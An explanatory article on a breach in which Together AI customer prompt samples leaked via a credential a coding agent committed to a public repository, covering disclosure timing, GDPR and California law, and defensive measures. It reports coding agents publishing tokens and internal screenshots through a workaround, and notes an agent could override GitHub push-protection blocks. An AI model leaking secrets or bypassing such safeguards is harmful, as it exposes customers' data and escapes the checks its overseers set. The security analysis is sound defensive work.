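In the first case, Together AI would have known for four months that an outsider had its customers' prompts, while any real credentials in those prompts may still have worked. In the second, it would have told customers fairly quickly but taken far too long to notice the theft. A company that finds a working credential in public code should immediately check whether anyone has used it. If Together AI reversed the commit in the summer, it had a reason to look for unexpected downloads then. The third case, the most favorable to the company, requires the credential to have still been exposed or usable in the autumn.

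Smart Industry's *Data breaches escalate to records amid slow disclosure by supply chain companies* cites a study by Black Kite, a risk-rating company, of breaches at suppliers. The median time to detect an intrusion was 10 days, and the median delay before public disclosure was 73 days. Together AI would have been much slower than that in the first case and much faster in the third. The median is not a high standard, though, since an attacker can do damage with a stolen key within hours.

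Some AI companies have been much quicker. Hugging Face disclosed its July intrusion the same week it detected it, and NEAR AI published its report on 9 November, a day after the intruder could have been reading requests. Hugging Face was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, so a company can warn customers before it finishes its review. Early notices tend to need correcting, as Cursor's and Notion's did, but customers can start replacing keys without knowing the final count.

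The Dragos study may have influenced when Together AI published its notice. Dragos had warned the three breached providers before it published, and security researchers often agree on a publication date with the companies they warn. Faisal reports that Novita published its notice on the same day as Together AI, and OpenRouter was encouraging all affected providers to write up their incidents. But Together AI might have published a notice anyway. It might have been preparing the notice for weeks, or have learned of the download only shortly before.

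### What the law requires

European and Californian law both set rules for telling people about a data breach. Whether either applied here depends on whose data was in the prompts. Determining whether Together AI complied would also require the missing dates.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a German insurer sends policyholders' details to a model at Together AI, the insurer is normally the controller and Together AI the processor. California's breach law, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, makes a similar distinction between a business that owns or licenses data and one that only maintains it.

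| Rule | Who must tell whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor tells controller | Processor becomes aware of the breach | "Without undue delay" |
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller tells the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller tells the people concerned, if the risk to them is likely to be high | Controller becomes aware of the breach | "Without undue delay" |
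| California, data held for others | Holder tells the owner or licensee | Holder discovers the breach | Immediately |
| California, own or licensed data | Business tells California residents | Business discovers the breach or hears of it | 30 calendar days |

California's 30-day limit took effect on 1 January 2026. A business can take longer if the police need the delay, or if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems.

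The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, treats a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The German insurer may not have been that certain after reading a public notice about "a subset of prompts". If Together AI wrote to the insurer on the morning of Monday, 23 November, to confirm that the intruder had taken the insurer's prompts and that they contained personal data, the insurer would have had until Thursday morning to tell its regulator. It could have reported what it knew by then and added the rest later.

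According to the board, a processor must tell the controller once it has established that a breach occurred, without first assessing the risk to people. So if Together AI already knew that the samples contained a European customer's personal data, its review of the samples would not by itself justify waiting to tell that customer.

The GDPR's duties apply only to personal data, and a company can't tell whether a prompt contains any without examining it. A large set of coding prompts almost certainly will. When an agent looks up a project's history, Git prints the name and email address of everyone who made a change, and both are personal data under European law.

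California's definition is narrower and mainly covers a person's name combined with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number or medical information, and a username or email address combined with a password for an online account. Neither the project history nor a database key on its own would count. A spreadsheet of patients would count under both laws. Two customers who sent the same model a similar number of prompts on 4 July could therefore have quite different duties.

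It is also uncertain whether Together AI was a controller or a processor when it ran the tests. A company that uses personal data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, even if it first received the data as a processor. If Together AI was testing for its own purposes, the 72-hour deadline for telling a regulator would have applied to the company itself. If the testing was part of the service its customers had ordered, it would have been their processor. The answer depends on the same unclear "authorization" as the question of consent.

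### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

Faisal lists four changes Together AI has made since the incident. One makes ZDR the default for new accounts, and the other three concern how its engineers and coding agents work. One of those three is to use "scoped or short-lived credentials, and keyless access where supported". A scoped credential works only for certain stores or actions, and a short-lived one expires after a set time.

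Suppose the company has 20 private stores: 19 hold models and one holds the prompt samples. One engineer gives an agent a permanent token for all 20. Another gives an agent a token that can read a single store for an hour. Each agent pastes its token into a test and pushes the test to a public repository. The second token has 30 minutes left when this happens.

| What happens next | Permanent token for all 20 stores | One-hour token for one store |
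|---|---|---|
| A thief tries the token after 5 minutes | It opens all 20 stores | It opens one store |
| A thief tries it after 40 minutes | It opens all 20 stores | It has expired |
| Engineers reverse the commit but forget to revoke the token | It keeps working | It expires by itself |
| Someone finds the token in a fork three months later | It works unless the company has revoked it | It expired long ago |

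If the second agent only needed to download a model, a thief using its access token would get a model but no prompts, however quickly they acted. If the agent was testing software on the prompts, its access token would have to give access to the prompt store, and 25 minutes would be more than enough time to copy everything in it. A thousand prompts of 100,000 tokens each come to roughly 400 megabytes of text, which takes about half a minute to download on a 100-megabit connection.

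Limiting the credential to one store would therefore have prevented this leak if the agent didn't need the prompts. If it did need them, only the time limit could have helped, and only if the intruder was slow. It's still unclear why the agent had access to the credential, and so whether it needed the prompts. Either way, the limits would reduce the damage if another credential were exposed.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) shows the danger of a credential that never expires. The owner of an installation of LiteLLM, a program that gives software access to many AI models, had not revoked its master key after the key leaked. Attackers used the key to steal GitHub tokens and then publish a malicious software package that stole more credentials.

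Cursor's key could only read from one store, but that store contained other credentials, so the key's narrow permissions gave limited protection. Foma (2026), a blog note on the attack, argues that any record of what a coding agent has seen will contain the secrets it saw, so software should remove them before saving the record. Foma's other example is Hermes, an open-source agent that saved the full request, including its key, whenever a call to a model failed. When users exported their settings to share them, Hermes left out the files known to hold secrets but included these saved requests. Foma found seven of them on its own system, each with a working key.

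Keyless access removes the permanent credential. When an approved job needs a file, the platform running it issues a signed statement identifying the job. The storage service checks the signature and what that job may open, then returns a temporary token. An agent can still paste the temporary token into a file, but there is no permanent credential for it to find. The method works only if the storage service accepts such statements, which is presumably why Together AI added "where supported". It also moves some of the risk to the approved job, because anyone who can change what the job does can use its access.

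### Checking code before it is public

Together AI now checks every pull request for credentials, but in a public repository the proposed code is already visible by then.

The company could close this gap by having agents work in a private copy of *xorl* and publishing only changes that have passed the scan. It would have to leave out the private copy's history, which could still contain tokens that someone had added and later removed. GitHub's push protection is simpler because it blocks the upload itself. But by default a user can override the block by giving a reason, and an agent with that user's permissions may be able to do the same. The owner can require someone else to approve each override.

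Checking pull requests also misses any change made without one. An agent with permission to push straight to the main version of the code would bypass the check unless the repository's settings forbid it. A scanner that searches text for credentials won't detect other confidential material, such as the internal screenshots that agents posted on GitHub. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) attributes those uploads to a workaround the agents used to share images.

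### New rules for coding agents

The remaining change is an update to the development processes that govern coding agents. Faisal gives no details. How well the update works will depend on whether Together AI relies on instructions or on technical limits.

An instruction such as "never commit a secret" is easy to add and probably prevents some mistakes, but it fails when the agent doesn't recognize a string as a secret or loses track of the rule during a long task. A technical limit works even if the agent makes a mistake. For example, the agent can run in an isolated environment that contains no tokens, so it has none to publish. When a test needs a private model, a small program outside that environment adds the token to the request and passes back only the model.

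The agent could still publish whatever the token gives access to. If the outside program also fetched prompt samples, the agent might save a few as test data and commit them, making customers' text public even though no credential leaked. So the company would also have to keep the agent away from the prompts or require approval before it publishes anything.

An engineer who approves 50 harmless commits in a day may not read the 51st closely. It would make more sense to require human approval only when code is about to become public, because that happens less often and mistakes there are hardest to undo. The screenshots are also a reason to give agents a private place for any images or files they legitimately need to share, since they may otherwise use a public one.

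Together AI's changes to credentials and code checks are sensible, and either could have prevented this leak in some circumstances. But all three changes to its engineering practices aim to keep outsiders from reaching stored prompts. None of the changes Faisal lists would limit how long engineers keep test prompts or require them to remove passwords before storing the prompts. If the company still collects prompts from customers who have left storage on, a future copy could be as valuable to a thief as the one that leaked.

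### What affected customers can do

A customer who used MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2.6 through Together AI in June or July should first check its billing and usage records to see which models it used on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July. Checking the days on either side as well is safer, because Faisal doesn't give a time zone, and 6 p.m. on 3 July in California was already 4 July in London. The company says the requests came "primarily" from those four days, so a customer with very sensitive data should check all of June and July. Anyone who used a router also needs the router's records, because a request for Kimi K2.6 may have gone to a different provider.

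These records rarely include the prompts. The text may survive in the customer's logs, or in session histories that the coding assistant saved on programmers' machines, and the customer can run a secret scanner over it. The last requests in each session are the best place to start, because they usually repeat most of what came before, including the model's earlier answers. If the text is gone, the customer should list every credential the agent could have read at the time and assume the prompts contained them all.

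The next step is to replace those credentials, starting with any that work from the open internet or can change data. To avoid an outage, the customer can create the new key, switch its software over and then revoke the old key. If someone else appears to have used the old key already, the customer should revoke that key first and accept the outage.

The customer also needs to check its access logs from 24 June onward. Warning signs include logins from unfamiliar places, new users and new keys. In Amazon account logs, software used by one attacker in the Dragos study identified itself as "artex-agent" or "artex-judge-r121", according to The Hacker News. No public evidence links that attacker to Together AI, and KBY Technologies notes that only a small fraction of the traffic carried such labels. A match would be a strong lead, but an attacker could well have got in without leaving one.

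Customers who kept only Amazon's default event history can't rule out that someone used their keys in July. That history goes back 90 days, so on the day of the notice it reached only to 23 August. It also leaves out most reads of stored files, which are logged only if the account holder chooses to record them. These customers should review every user and key now in their accounts and remove any that nobody can explain.

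Customers whose prompts contained other people's personal data should ask Together AI which requests the intruder took, when the download happened and when the company learned of it. Under the GDPR, a processor must help the controller meet its duties after a breach, so European customers have a legal basis for asking. Customers who used Together AI through a routing service will probably have to ask that service first.
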